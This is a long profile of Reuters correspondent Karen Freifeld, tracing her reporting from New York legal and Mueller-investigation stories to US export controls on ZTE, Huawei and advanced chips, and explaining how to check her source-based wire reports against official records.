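# Karen Freifeld: from legal reporting to the Reuters export controls beat

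## Who Karen Freifeld is and what her beat covers

Karen Freifeld is a Reuters correspondent who reports mainly on US export controls, the rules that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain buyers. Most of that work concerns advanced computer chips and China. She previously covered New York's courts, prosecutors and financial regulators, and Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election.

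There is little published biographical material about Karen Freifeld. Her author page on The Daily Signal, an American news site that reprints her work, describes her only as "a correspondent for Reuters". Anyone tracing her career has to rely on her bylines.

The earliest firm date is 5 February 2010, when she was writing for Bloomberg News. Mildenberg and Freifeld (2010), *BofA’s Lewis Faces Squeeze by Cuomo Over Merrill Deal*, covered the civil fraud suit that Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, had filed the day before against Bank of America and its former chief executive. By early 2014 she was at Reuters. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade site, carries undated reprints of her reports on Bank of America's $8.5 billion settlement with investors in mortgage securities, most of which a New York judge approved that January. The trade publication Insurance Journal lists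 ten of her reports with dates, from a $50,000 settlement over data breaches at Trump's hotels in September 2016 to the Manhattan district attorney's inquiry into possible insurance and bank fraud by Trump in August 2020. Her Mueller reports and much of her reporting on ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company, also date from those years. The Japan Times' author page, *Karen Freifeld*, lists twenty reports between March 2023 and October 2025, sixteen of them on export controls. She still takes other assignments, and on 31 May 2026 she reported from Newark, New Jersey, on protests outside an immigrant detention centre.

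These lists are not a fair sample of her work, because each outlet chose which stories to reprint. An insurance journal picks up stories about insurers, banks and their regulators, while a Tokyo newspaper picks up stories about chips, Japan and China. Some of the apparent shift from New York law to export controls between 2020 and 2023 comes from the change of outlet. The concentration on chips is real enough, since a newspaper can only reprint what she wrote, but sixteen in twenty is a poor measure of how she divides her time.

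The dates she left Bloomberg and joined Reuters are undocumented, as is any formal change of beat. Her "move" to export controls is inferred from her bylines, and the ZTE reports suggest that her legal and export controls coverage overlapped for years. Automated profiles of journalists do not provide the missing information. The journalist.net profile *Karen Freifeld* places her in the United Kingdom and gives August 2026 as the date of a report on a subpoena that Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, received in 2018.

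### The Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Justice Department

Her current beat centres on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls on commercial and dual-use goods. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military applications; a chip used to train a shopping recommender can also help to design a weapon. BIS's rules depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Officials can tighten the controls on any of these points, for example by lowering a performance threshold, adding a country or naming a company.

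Sanctions ban or limit dealings with named countries, companies or people, and in the US the Treasury Department runs most of them. Unlike BIS's controls, which focus on goods, Treasury sanctions mostly focus on the parties and the money, so a bank that moves funds for a sanctioned Iranian company can break the rules even if no American product is shipped. State regulators sometimes get involved too. One of Freifeld's reports on PropertyCasualty360 describes subpoenas from New York's insurance regulator to four insurers over possible sanctions violations involving Iran, so she was already covering sanctions in her New York reporting.

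To convict a company or person of breaking export controls or sanctions, the Justice Department must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did so wilfully. BIS and the Treasury can impose civil fines without proving intent, and BIS may fine a violator up to twice the value of the offending transactions. In April 2025 The Japan Times carried a report in which Freifeld's sources expected TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Under the BIS limit, a fine of that size implies at least $500 million in suspect sales. A single case can involve all three departments, as ZTE's did in 2017.

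The word "blacklist" in headlines can be confusing because journalists use it for several different lists. In January 2025 Freifeld reported that the Defense Department had added Tencent and the battery maker CATL to its list of companies that it says work with China's military. Both companies called their inclusion a mistake. Being on that list damages a company's reputation and its prospects with the Pentagon, but does not by itself stop American suppliers from shipping to it. The BIS list, which most of her "blacklist" stories are about, can block those shipments.

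### One shipment of chips

US export controls can apply to chips that never enter the United States. For example, a Californian company might design an AI chip that is made in Taiwan, and a distributor might want to send a thousand of them to a data centre in Malaysia. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to some goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The Taiwanese factory uses American design software and machines, so its chips can fall under the rule. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so controls that stopped at the US border would miss much of the trade.

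The distributor needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if the chip exceeds the bureau's performance thresholds and is going to certain countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) added Malaysia and four other countries to the licence requirement in November 2026, with an exception for buyers that belong to American companies. The distributor's application names the goods, the quantity, the buyer, the final user and the purpose. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments, then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

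The answer can depend on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive specified US goods without a licence. If the Malaysian operator is on it, the distributor may need a licence even for ordinary servers that any other firm in the country could buy without one. BIS can still grant a licence, but for many listed companies it presumes it will refuse, and many suppliers never apply.

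Now suppose BIS grants the licence and the distributor quietly sends half of the chips on to Shenzhen. The licence covered a data centre in Malaysia, so the onward shipment breaks its terms. BIS can fine the distributor or put it on the Entity List, which makes it hard for the company to buy US-controlled goods. BIS can also issue a denial order, a harsher penalty that bars the company from buying, selling, carrying or servicing those goods and bars anyone else from supplying it with them. Such an order can halt production at a manufacturer that depends on American parts, as happened to ZTE in 2018.

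The Treasury gets involved only if the distributor, the Shenzhen buyer or a bank between them is under sanctions. The Justice Department gets involved if investigators find evidence of intent, such as false paperwork or messages between staff about how to hide the real customer. One diversion can therefore lead to a BIS order, an indictment and a settlement, months or years apart, and a reporter on this beat has to watch for each in a different place.

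### How a wire report is made, and what "sources say" means

Reuters is a wire agency, which sells its reports to financial firms and other news organisations as well as publishing them itself. Its clients trade on the news, so an agency often sends out a short first version and then lengthens it. Bloomberg works in much the same way, as the 2010 report by Mildenberg and Freifeld shows. Its headline carries the tag "Update1", and a note above the text lists what is new. Besides the two reporters, it names two colleagues in Washington and New York who assisted, and two editors. *Businessweek*'s website ran the report, which quotes Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, and the institute kept a copy.

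Freifeld's byline on a wire report is evidence that she contributed to it, but not necessarily that she wrote it alone. Three reporters share the byline on the December 2016 Insurance Journal report that the Justice Department wanted $5 billion to $7 billion from Credit Suisse over mortgage securities. The date on a report may also be later than the event it covers. Insurance Journal dated her report of a Manhattan judge's ruling Thursday, 14 December 2017, but the judge had ruled that Tuesday. Client outlets may also write their own headlines and cut the text, so the headline on a reprint is not necessarily hers or Reuters'.

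The larger difference between her reports is where the facts come from. In the Bank of America report, nearly every serious allegation comes from Cuomo's 86-page complaint, testimony and documents given to Congress, or a named lawyer's statement. A reader who doubts a line can look up the document. Readers can't check a source-based report this way, because it relies on unnamed people who know of a decision or plan, usually before it is official. From the usual phrases ("sources say", "a person familiar with the matter"), the reader learns only that such people exist. The reporter knows who they are. They may be officials, company employees, lawyers or lobbyists, and some will want the plan to succeed while others hope publicity will stop it.

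Small differences in wording matter in these reports. Two of the TSMC reports that The Japan Times reprinted in October and November 2024 have "source says" in the headline, while the April 2025 report on the possible fine has "sources say". Several sources are better than one, but they may not be independent, since they may all have attended the same meeting. The verb "ordered" describes something that has happened, while "eyes", "to push" and "could face" describe intentions or possibilities. A report of an intention can be accurate when it is published even if the government later drops the plan.

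To check such a report, a reader needs its date, its exact claim and the place where an official version would appear. New BIS rules and additions to the Entity List are published in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal. BIS publishes its penalties and denial orders, the Treasury announces its sanctions, and court dockets record prosecutions. The reader can then check whether the report and the official record agree on which goods and which countries or companies are affected, and from what date.

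On 30 April 2025, The Japan Times carried Freifeld's report that Trump officials were considering changes to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into tiers for access to American AI chips. The changes would possibly include an end to the tiers. Eight days later, the paper carried her report that the administration would rescind and replace the rule, which a Commerce Department spokeswoman called "overly complex" and "unenforceable". The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a document that dates the announcement to May 2025 and adds that the government had never enforced the rule. The first report was right that the administration wanted to change the rule, but the eventual decision went further than the report had suggested. The second was correct about the decision, but a reader who looked for the rescission in the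 *Federal Register* that summer would not have found it and might have wrongly concluded that the story was false.

Some reports can't be checked against an official text. US law keeps licence applications and BIS's decisions on them confidential. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, without publishing a rule, so an order like the one to TSMC that Freifeld reported in November 2024 may leave no public notice. In such cases, the company itself is often the best source of confirmation. In April 2025, for example, the American chip designer Nvidia said in a securities filing that the government now required a licence for its H20 chip, which it had built for the Chinese market.

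## Reporting on New York regulators and the Mueller investigation

Much of Freifeld's legal reporting from 2013 to 2019 is easier to check because prosecutors file their accusations in court and political campaigns have to disclose their finances. This includes some reports that were originally based on unnamed sources.

### New York's regulators and prosecutors

In July 2013 Eliot Spitzer, who had resigned as governor of New York five years earlier over a prostitution scandal, entered the race for New York City comptroller, the city's chief financial officer. The journalist.net profile credits Freifeld with a report on his comeback. The copy on The Independent's site, *'Sheriff of Wall Street' Eliot Spitzer ready for comeback*, credits only Reuters, so her authorship is probable but unconfirmed. Spitzer hoped voters would forgive him, but he lost the Democratic primary that September to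 Scott Stringer. The citywide result was closer than the one in Manhattan, where Stringer was borough president and received 109,851 votes to Spitzer's 68,794, according to the New York City Board of Elections' *Statement and Return Report for Certification* (2013).

Her byline is confirmed on two 2014 reports about foreign banks and US sanctions. The French bank BNP Paribas had agreed that June to pay $8.97 billion for processing payments that involved sanctioned countries, mainly Sudan. Freifeld and Viswanatha (2014), in *Cuomo intervened in BNP deal to get $1 billion more*, described the dispute over the money. Benjamin Lawsky, who ran the state's Department of Financial Services, could revoke BNP's licence to operate in New York, so the settlement needed his signature. According to three unnamed people, officials in the talks heard that he would not sign unless the state got more. Cyrus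 Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, then gave up $1.05 billion of the $2.2 billion due to his office.

The evidence for that story is uneven. A side agreement documents the transfer; Vance signed it on 29 June and a lawyer for Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it the next day. The only source for Cuomo's phone call asking Vance for the money is one unnamed person. Lawsky's spokesman did not dispute that the governor's office helped divide the money, and called its involvement appropriate, but he insisted that regulators and law enforcement alone had set the penalties.

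In the second report, *U.S. probing Standard Chartered over Dubai banking*, published on 31 October 2014, Freifeld (2014) disclosed that US authorities were investigating London-based Standard Chartered over accounts held by Iranian-controlled businesses in Dubai. Court papers in the BNP case described an unnamed British bank that had blocked a payment in December 2011 and stopped dealing with one such company because of its ties to Iran. BNP kept processing the company's payments for nearly a year, in transactions worth over half a billion dollars. One of Freifeld's sources identified the British bank as Standard Chartered.

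Her sources expected prosecutors to extend Standard Chartered's deferred prosecution agreements, which suspend criminal charges while a company meets certain conditions, and thought another fine was possible. Both happened, though the fine took more than four years. In April 2019 the bank agreed to pay US and British authorities $1.1 billion, ending an investigation begun about five years earlier, according to Arab News' *Standard Chartered to pay $1.1bn for sanctions violations* (2019). Iran Watch's *Standard Charter Bank Admits to Illegally Processing Transactions* (2019) adds that the Justice Department extended its agreement with the bank by two more years.

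Official documents in such cases can mislead too, because a regulator writes a settlement order to justify the penalty. An export lawyer at Export Law Blog objected that New York's order against BNP counted $160 billion in Iranian transactions between 2002 and 2012, although federal rules allowed many offshore Iranian payments to pass through New York until November 2008. If the objection is right, a report that called the full $160 billion illegal would have been wrong. The objection does not apply to the Sudanese payments, which were the core of the case.

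Two of the New York reports linked to her date from 2018. The first is a March report on the Weinstein Company, Harvey Weinstein's film studio, and the evidence linking her to it is again the journalist.net profile. Eric Schneiderman, the state's attorney general, had sued the company and the Weinstein brothers, which disrupted takeover talks. An investor group led by Maria Contreras-Sweet then agreed to buy the studio's assets, put a majority of women on the board and set up a fund of $80 million to $90 million for victims. The agreement collapsed within days, after the buyers found debts they had not known about. The studio filed for bankruptcy, and another investor, Lantern Capital, bought the assets that July.

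Freifeld's byline appears on *Michael Cohen hit with subpoena in Trump Foundation investigation* (2018), which The Independent published on 22 August, the day after Cohen pleaded guilty to eight federal charges. New York's tax department had subpoenaed Trump's former lawyer as part of an inquiry into Trump's charity, which the attorney general was already suing. The Independent's version presents the subpoena as fact and quotes only named people, but it quotes the tax department's spokesman only on the department's plans to work with other agencies. The Reuters version, *New York subpoenas ex-Trump attorney Cohen in Trump Foundation probe*, attributes the news of the subpoena to a state official who requested anonymity. Whoever removed that attribution, readers of The Independent could not tell that the news had come from an unnamed official.

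The Associated Press reported the story first. Klepper (2018), in *New York state subpoenas Michael Cohen in Trump Foundation investigation*, attributed it to an official in Cuomo's administration, possibly the same person. The attorney general's lawsuit ended in November 2019, when a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million to charities.

### The lawyers in the Mueller investigation

The Justice Department appointed Mueller in May 2017, two months after ZTE pleaded guilty in its export controls case. Freifeld's early reports on the investigation were about the lawyers. On 10 July 2017, Freifeld reported in *Donald Trump Jr. just hired a new lawyer for Russia investigations* that the president's son had retained Alan Futerfas, a New York defence lawyer. Futerfas and Trump Jr.'s office confirmed it on the record, and BuzzFeed News' *Donald Trump Jr. Has Hired A Lawyer Who Has Handled Organized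 Crime* credited Reuters with the news.

Freifeld's profile of Futerfas, *Donald Trump Jr hires former mob lawyer Alan Futerfas to represent him* (2017), followed the next day. In 1997 Futerfas had won a new trial for a Mafia captain after it emerged that an FBI agent had leaked information to fuel a gang war. He also played bass trombone in a Manhattan orchestra. The profile's praise for him comes from John Moscow, a former Manhattan prosecutor who had come across Futerfas in a tax case. Freifeld and Viswanatha had also quoted Moscow in 2014 on Cuomo and the BNP money, so her New York contacts evidently remained useful on a Washington story.

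Freifeld next profiled Greg Andres, who had also made his name in New York. Freifeld (2017), in *Greg Andres*, reported that the former Brooklyn prosecutor had become the sixteenth lawyer on Mueller's team, which Mueller's spokesman confirmed. She also included a forecast from Robert Ray, who had led the Whitewater investigation of Bill Clinton in its last years. Ray took the hiring as a sign that the inquiry would run "well into 2018". He had no inside knowledge, but the inquiry did last that long, ending in March 2019. Andres helped prosecute Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, at his trial in the summer of 2018.

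Named lawyers are accountable for what they say, but they speak for a client. When he took the case, Futerfas told Reuters there was "nothing to all of the media buzz" about Trump Jr.'s June 2016 meeting with a Russian lawyer (Fortune, 2017). The next day Trump Jr. published the emails that set up the meeting. In them, an intermediary offered him damaging material on Hillary Clinton as part of Russian government support for his father. Mueller charged nobody over the meeting, so Futerfas had a point about the legal risk, but his remark was a poor guide to what the emails contained.

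Trump's written answers to Mueller posed a similar problem because reporters could not see them at first. The journalist.net profile lists reports by Freifeld on the answers in September and November 2018. A related mid-November story by Mason, Brice and colleagues (2018) credits her with "additional reporting". When Trump submitted the answers on 20 November, the news came from his lawyer Rudy Giuliani, who praised the president's "unprecedented cooperation". According to Global News' *Giuliani says Trump submitted written answers to Robert Mueller’s questions* (2018), Mueller's spokesman declined to comment, and an unnamed source identified one of the topics they covered.

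Mueller's report, published in April 2019, included Trump's written answers to his questions. In one answer, reproduced in WHYY's *Full text of Mueller’s questions and Trump’s answers*, Trump said he had "no independent recollection" of how much of four days in June 2016 he had spent in Trump Tower. Mueller considered the answers inadequate.

### Who paid Trump's lawyers

On 19 September 2017 Freifeld and her colleague Ginger Gibson reported that Trump was paying his lawyers in the Russia investigation with money from his re-election campaign and the Republican National Committee (RNC). Their initial report relied on two unnamed sources. Mother Jones' *Trump Is Using Campaign Funds to Pay Mounting Legal Bills* (2017) drew on that version, when the amounts were still unclear. CNN then reported that the RNC had paid more than $230,000. The Independent ran Freifeld and Gibson's story the next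 morning as *Donald Trump 'using Republican National Committee donations'* (2017). By then, an RNC spokeswoman had confirmed payments of $100,000 to John Dowd, Trump's lead lawyer, and $131,250 to the firm of Jay Sekulow, another of his lawyers. Dowd told the reporters it was "none of your business".

The Federal Election Commission's *MUR 7390* (2021) records that the RNC's own accounts list both payments, for the same amounts, on 25 August 2017, so the sources were right about the party. The evidence about the campaign is weaker. The campaign payments that the commission examined went to Jones Day, the campaign's own law firm, and to Futerfas, who represented the president's son. One of the two sources had said it was unclear how the president's costs would be split between the campaign and the party. Trump later began paying his own bills, and according to a report in the Kyiv Post, his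 attorneys confirmed that he would no longer use donations to the campaign or the party. That suggests the campaign had been paying some of his bills, but does not show how much.

Campaign filings are reliable for the period they cover, but that period may have ended months before a reporter reads them. Freifeld and Gibson reported that the campaign had paid Futerfas $50,000, and correctly attributed the figure to a July filing. By then the campaign had paid him another $89,259 in July and $148,665 in August, bringing the total to $287,924, nearly six times the reported figure. Those payments appeared only in the next filing, due in mid-October.

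Barber (2018), a Washington lawyer, attached the report as evidence to her legal complaint, *Misuse of campaign funds for legal fees for candidate Donald Trump*, and swore that her numbered claims were facts taken from the article. Freifeld and Gibson had quoted an election lawyer as saying that *public* campaign funds generally cannot pay for criminal investigations, in contrast to the private donations Trump had raised. Barber repeated the rule without the contrast, which made the payments look unlawful. The commission staff's analysis also misattributes the article's figure of about $4 million for Jones Day to "people familiar with the matter", although Freifeld and Gibson took it from campaign filings.

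In September 2021 the commission found no reason to believe that Trump or his campaign had broken the law, because the investigations concerned his campaign and his duties as president. It dismissed the complaint against the RNC without settling the legal question. The party had paid from a special account meant for recounts and "other legal proceedings", a phrase the commission had never defined. None of this contradicts the original report, which said the rules let candidates use private donations for legal bills arising from their candidacy.

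### The Manafort filing

Freifeld's report on Manafort, written with Nathan Layne, relies on court papers and cites no unnamed sources. Manafort had pleaded guilty in September 2018 and promised to cooperate truthfully with Mueller, whose office later accused him of lying about five subjects. On 15 January 2019 the office filed its evidence in 188 heavily redacted pages. Layne and Freifeld (2019) led *Paul Manafort* with the new detail that in January 2017, five months after he left the campaign, Manafort had told his former business partner Richard Gates that he was using intermediaries to "get people appointed in the Administration".

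A claim like this can look firmer than it is because it appears in a court document. The reporters took it from an FBI agent's sworn statement about what Manafort had told Gates. The FBI presumably got it from Gates, who was cooperating with Mueller after pleading guilty to charges that included lying to the FBI. The agent was trying to show that Manafort had lied, and Weiland (2019) notes in *Declaration in Support of the Government's Breach Determination and Sentencing* that the statement leaves out some of the FBI's evidence. Layne and Freifeld attributed the detail to the filing and warned that the redactions made it hard to tell whether the filing contained anything major.

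Four weeks later Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled on the five alleged lies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2019) upheld three of the accusations. Prosecutors failed to prove the other two, including the accusation that Manafort had lied about his contacts with the administration, the subject of the report's opening. Jackson decided only whether Manafort had intentionally lied to investigators about such contacts, not whether the conversation with Gates took place. Anyone who read the January report and missed the February order would have thought the accusation stronger than it proved to be.

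Manafort's lawyers also said that any incorrect statements were unintentional, and Layne and Freifeld included that reply. Jackson, however, found that Manafort had intentionally made several false statements about his dealings with Konstantin Kilimnik, a former business partner whom Mueller had linked to Russian intelligence. Fleishman (2019), in *Manafort Lawyers Accidentally Reveal Trump’s Campaign Chair Shared Polling Data*, reported that the lawyers had accidentally revealed some of those dealings in a badly redacted document filed on 8 January. Readers could recover the hidden text, which disclosed that Manafort had shared the campaign's polling data with Kilimnik. What Kilimnik did with the data remained unclear until April 2021, when the Treasury imposed sanctions on him and said that he had passed polling and strategy information to Russian intelligence.

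## The ZTE and Huawei cases

Freifeld was already covering an export controls case when the Justice Department appointed Mueller. In March 2017 she reported that ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and smartphones, would plead guilty to conspiring to ship American goods illegally to Iran. She followed that case, and then the one against ZTE's larger rival Huawei, while also writing about Trump's lawyers and Manafort. Both began as legal stories about charges and fines but became stories about supply, because the Commerce Department could cut the companies off from American technology. For Huawei, the most important technology was chips.

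### ZTE's guilty plea

Reuters' reporting prompted the ZTE investigation. In March 2012 Steve Stecklow, a Reuters investigative reporter, revealed that ZTE had signed contracts to ship American hardware and software worth millions of dollars to Iran's largest telecoms carrier. BIS, the Commerce Department's export controls bureau, began investigating that year. ZTE stopped sending American equipment to Iran, but in November 2013 its managers planned to resume, and shipments restarted in 2014. Its outside lawyers, who did not know this, assured the Justice Department that the sales had ended. In early 2016 ZTE set up a team of about 13 employees to remove records of the later sales from its databases, and it deleted the team's emails every night.

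*Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) and a Justice Department statement from the same day give the official account of these events. BIS put ZTE on the Entity List on 7 March 2016, mainly because of two internal company documents, one of which described how ZTE could use shell companies to get controlled goods to Iran. American suppliers could still ship to ZTE under a temporary general licence, which BIS extended several times, at its discretion, for a few months at a time. ZTE agreed to plead guilty after the Commerce Department threatened to cut off its supply of American parts.

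Freifeld and Jiang (2017) reported the settlement from New York and Hong Kong in *China's ZTE pleads guilty, settles U.S. sanctions case for nearly $900 million*. Sijia Jiang covered the company's side, including the 6 percent rise in its Hong Kong shares. The report relies on official statements, court documents and named sources, including the sanctions lawyer Tim O'Toole, who thought ZTE's attempts to obstruct the investigation were the main reason for such a large penalty.

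ZTE agreed to pay $892 million: about $430 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, $101 million to the Treasury and $361 million to the Commerce Department. BIS suspended a further $300 million for seven years, which ZTE would owe if it broke the agreement. Freifeld and Jiang included this suspended amount in the $661 million they gave as Commerce's share, but elsewhere in the report they called it "additional". Counting it twice brings the total to almost $1.5 billion instead of the correct $1.19 billion. Their headline figure correctly stated what ZTE had to pay at once.

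ZTE pleaded guilty before a federal judge two weeks later, on 22 March, according to ICE's *ZTE Corporation pleads guilty in Dallas to violating US sanctions laws* (2017). As Freifeld and Jiang had reported, the settlement also included a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms.

### The ban and the June 2018 deal

BIS activated that order on 15 April 2018. Stecklow and Freifeld broke the news the next day in *U.S. bans American companies from selling to China's ZTE*, citing US officials. BIS acted because ZTE had broken a promise to dismiss four senior employees and to reprimand 35 others or cut their bonuses. ZTE dismissed the four, but admitted in March 2018 that it had not disciplined the other 35. BIS had not accused ZTE of any new shipments to Iran.

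The follow-up, *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens fresh front* (Stecklow, Freifeld and Jiang, 2018), explained why a ban on American parts could destroy ZTE. American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's equipment. That share understates the problem, because Qualcomm made most of the chips in ZTE's phones, and a phone can't be sold without its main processor. Richard Windsor, an independent analyst, expected the ban to cover Google's app store too, and thought ZTE might lose all its Android business outside China. Eric Hirschhorn, a former Commerce official who had worked on the case, said the ban might put ZTE out of business, partly because foreign banks and companies would also avoid it. The ban also hurt American suppliers such as Acacia Communications, which had earned almost a third of its 2017 revenue from ZTE and whose shares fell 35 percent.

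ZTE soon ceased its major operations. In May Trump tweeted that "too many jobs in China" were being lost and that he had told the Commerce Department to find a solution, according to MPR News' *China's ZTE reportedly strikes preliminary deal to lift U.S. ban* (2018).

On 5 June, citing unnamed sources, Freifeld (2018) reported in *China's ZTE signed preliminary agreement to lift US ban* that ZTE had signed an agreement in principle over the weekend. Diane Bartz and Patricia Zengerle contributed from Washington. A Commerce spokesman responded that "no definitive agreement has been signed by both parties". This was compatible with Freifeld's report, which said that ZTE had signed the American draft but that the amended settlement was still unsigned. Two days later Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced the deal on television.

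Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018) and the Commerce Department (2018) set out the final terms, which were close to those Freifeld had reported.

| Term | Freifeld's report, 5 June | Settlement, 7 June |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1 billion fine, plus $400 million in escrow | The same |
| Total penalty | As much as $1.7 billion, counting $361 million paid in 2017 | $2.29 billion, counting all $892 million paid in 2017 |
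| Management | New board and executive team within 30 days | New board and new leadership at senior vice-president level and above |
| Monitoring | A compliance contractor in addition to the court's monitor | A compliance team chosen by BIS, for ten years |
| Disclosure | Calculations of US parts on a public website | The same, plus the export classification of ZTE's products |
| Future ban | Not mentioned | Denial order suspended for ten years |

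The two totals differ because Freifeld's sources counted only what ZTE had paid the Commerce Department in 2017, while the higher figure also includes the Justice Department and Treasury penalties. ZTE owed the same new money either way. The June report's omission of the suspended denial order was more serious, because it made the deal look more lenient than it was. The order allowed BIS to reimpose the April ban during the next decade. Ross stressed this when he announced the deal, saying "We still retain the power to shut them down again", according to Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

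Before the deal was official, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, responded to the report with a statement calling on Congress to block the agreement. On 7 June senators from both parties announced an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have blocked it, but the final law did not include the amendment.

ZTE paid the $1 billion in June. On 11 July Reuters reported an agreement on the escrow account, which the Commerce Department confirmed. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE deposited the $400 million. The ban had lasted just under three months. In April the brokerage Jefferies had expected a settlement within three to five months.

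### The criminal case against Huawei

In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, at the request of the United States. Freifeld explained the reason for the arrest on 6 December in *U.S. Probe Of China's Huawei Includes Bank Fraud Accusations*. People familiar with the investigation told her that US authorities suspected Huawei of using the global banking system, and the British bank HSBC in particular, to evade sanctions on Iran. Her article built on an April Reuters report that the United States had been investigating Huawei since at least 2016. The indictment unsealed in January 2019 included bank fraud charges, as her sources had indicated.

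The bank fraud charges depended on Huawei's relationship with Skycom, a company operating in Iran. HSBC had cleared more than $100 million for Skycom. Prosecutors said that Huawei controlled Skycom and had misled HSBC and other banks about the relationship. The case depended largely on what Huawei's executives had told their bankers, rather than on the goods, as in a traditional export controls case.

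Freifeld wanted to know how prosecutors had arrived at that approach. Emails from the Justice Department (2019), which the department later released under freedom of information law, show her asking on 30 January 2019 about a supposed 2017 turf war over the case between federal prosecutors in Washington and Brooklyn. Marc Raimondi, a department spokesman, told her that he didn't do "palace intrigue". She replied that the dispute had affected whether the government pursued Huawei for bank fraud or for more conventional export controls and sanctions offences. She had also heard that Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, had settled the matter. Raimondi gave her no information and complained to a colleague that she was relentless.

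She wrote again on 25 February about an internal HSBC investigation of Huawei, whose findings the bank had presented to the department in 2017. Her email listed seven points and gave officials until 5 p.m. to respond. In one, she asked whether HSBC's transactions for Skycom would have been legal if Huawei had not controlled the company, a question central to the bank fraud charge. In another, she wrote that HSBC had been trying at the time to get criminal charges against itself dismissed. This time Raimondi told colleagues that Freifeld was fair and extremely well sourced on ZTE and Huawei, and asked whether they could share anything. They declined to comment, as did the Brooklyn prosecutors' office. Reuters published its exclusive on the HSBC investigation that month.

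Raimondi also said Freifeld was on the reporting team whose work led to the ZTE investigation. His remark is weak evidence that she took part in the 2012 reporting, since he may have been thinking of the stories she wrote with Stecklow in 2018. The emails are better evidence of how she worked. When she approached the department, she already had most of her story and wanted officials to confirm it, correct it or fill specific gaps.

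Her first email about the turf war came fifteen days after her report with Nathan Layne on the Manafort filing. She had alternated between the two subjects since 2017, when the ZTE plea in March was followed by her reports on Trump Jr.'s lawyer in July and the Republican Party's legal payments in September. In 2018 she reported on ZTE in April and June, Cohen's subpoena in August and Meng's arrest in December. These dates do not suggest a clean change of beat. The Huawei case was also close to her earlier work on BNP Paribas and Standard Chartered, as it was in a Brooklyn court and involved a bank with a deferred prosecution agreement.

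That agreement became part of Huawei's defence. On 18 February 2020 Freifeld (2020) reported on a letter to the court in which Huawei's lawyers alleged that prosecutors had overlooked HSBC's continuing sanctions violations in return for its help against Huawei. She attributed the letter's claims to the lawyers throughout. HSBC replied that the Justice Department had found the bank in compliance with its 2012 agreement. In the letter, the lawyers raised the conflict of interest that Freifeld had asked the department about a year earlier.

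Meng never stood trial. She returned to China in September 2021 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in an exchange that also freed two Canadians held by China, and the charges against her were later dropped. Huawei's trial did not begin until September 2026. In *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*, Freifeld (2026) reported the verdict on 24 November: guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiring to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, which *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) called the most serious charge. The verdict therefore supported the bank fraud case that Freifeld's sources had described in 2018, although Huawei plans to appeal. The court will sentence the company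 in September 2027, according to *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026).

### Chips made abroad for Huawei

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, long before any verdict and less than four months after the charges became public. It cited the indictment among its reasons. By the end of the year, the list also included 114 of Huawei's affiliates.

The listing left a large gap. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed its own chips, and foundries outside mainland China, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, made them. The law firm Paul Hastings explained why the controls did not cover those chips. One rule applied to foreign goods only if their American content exceeded a certain percentage, and the existing Foreign Direct Product Rule did not cover the chips either. TSMC's use of American machines was not enough to bring its products under US law.

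Reuters reported in November 2019 that Washington might change the Foreign Direct Product Rule. *U.S. mulls cutting Huawei off from global chip suppliers* (Alper and Freifeld, 2020) gave the details on 18 February, the same date as Freifeld's report on the HSBC letter. Alexandra Alper wrote the text and Stephen Nellis contributed reporting. Two unnamed sources said officials had drafted a change that would require foreign companies using American chipmaking equipment to get a licence before supplying Huawei. One source said the aim was to stop every chip "that they can possibly control". The other cautioned that approval was far from certain. The draft was one of several options due for discussion at high-level meetings that week and the next.

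TSMC, a major producer of HiSilicon's chips, had the most to lose among foreign suppliers. It declined to answer what it called "hypothetical" questions, and Huawei did not respond. The Commerce Department would not discuss the draft, but a spokesman said the latest criminal charges against Huawei showed "the need for caution in considering license applications".

The officials who favoured the change thought the Entity List was too weak, because so many of Huawei's supply chains lay beyond American reach. The United States was also trying to persuade its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, on the grounds that China could use the equipment for spying, which Huawei denied. In discussing whether the plan could work, Alper and Freifeld cited the Chinese brokerage Everbright Securities, which had found that no production line in China used only Chinese equipment and that most chipmakers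 depended on American suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. This reliance on American equipment gave Washington its leverage over factories abroad.

Opponents within the administration feared antagonising Beijing, which had just signed a trade deal with the United States. They also worried that the restrictions would drive innovation offshore and help foreign competitors. Alper and Freifeld added that expanding US authority in this way could anger allies.

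*The Wall Street Journal* reported the same plan at about the same time, Shi (2020) noted in *US reportedly moves to restrict all Huawei access to US chip tech*. That makes it more likely that the draft existed, though the two newsrooms may have spoken to the same people.

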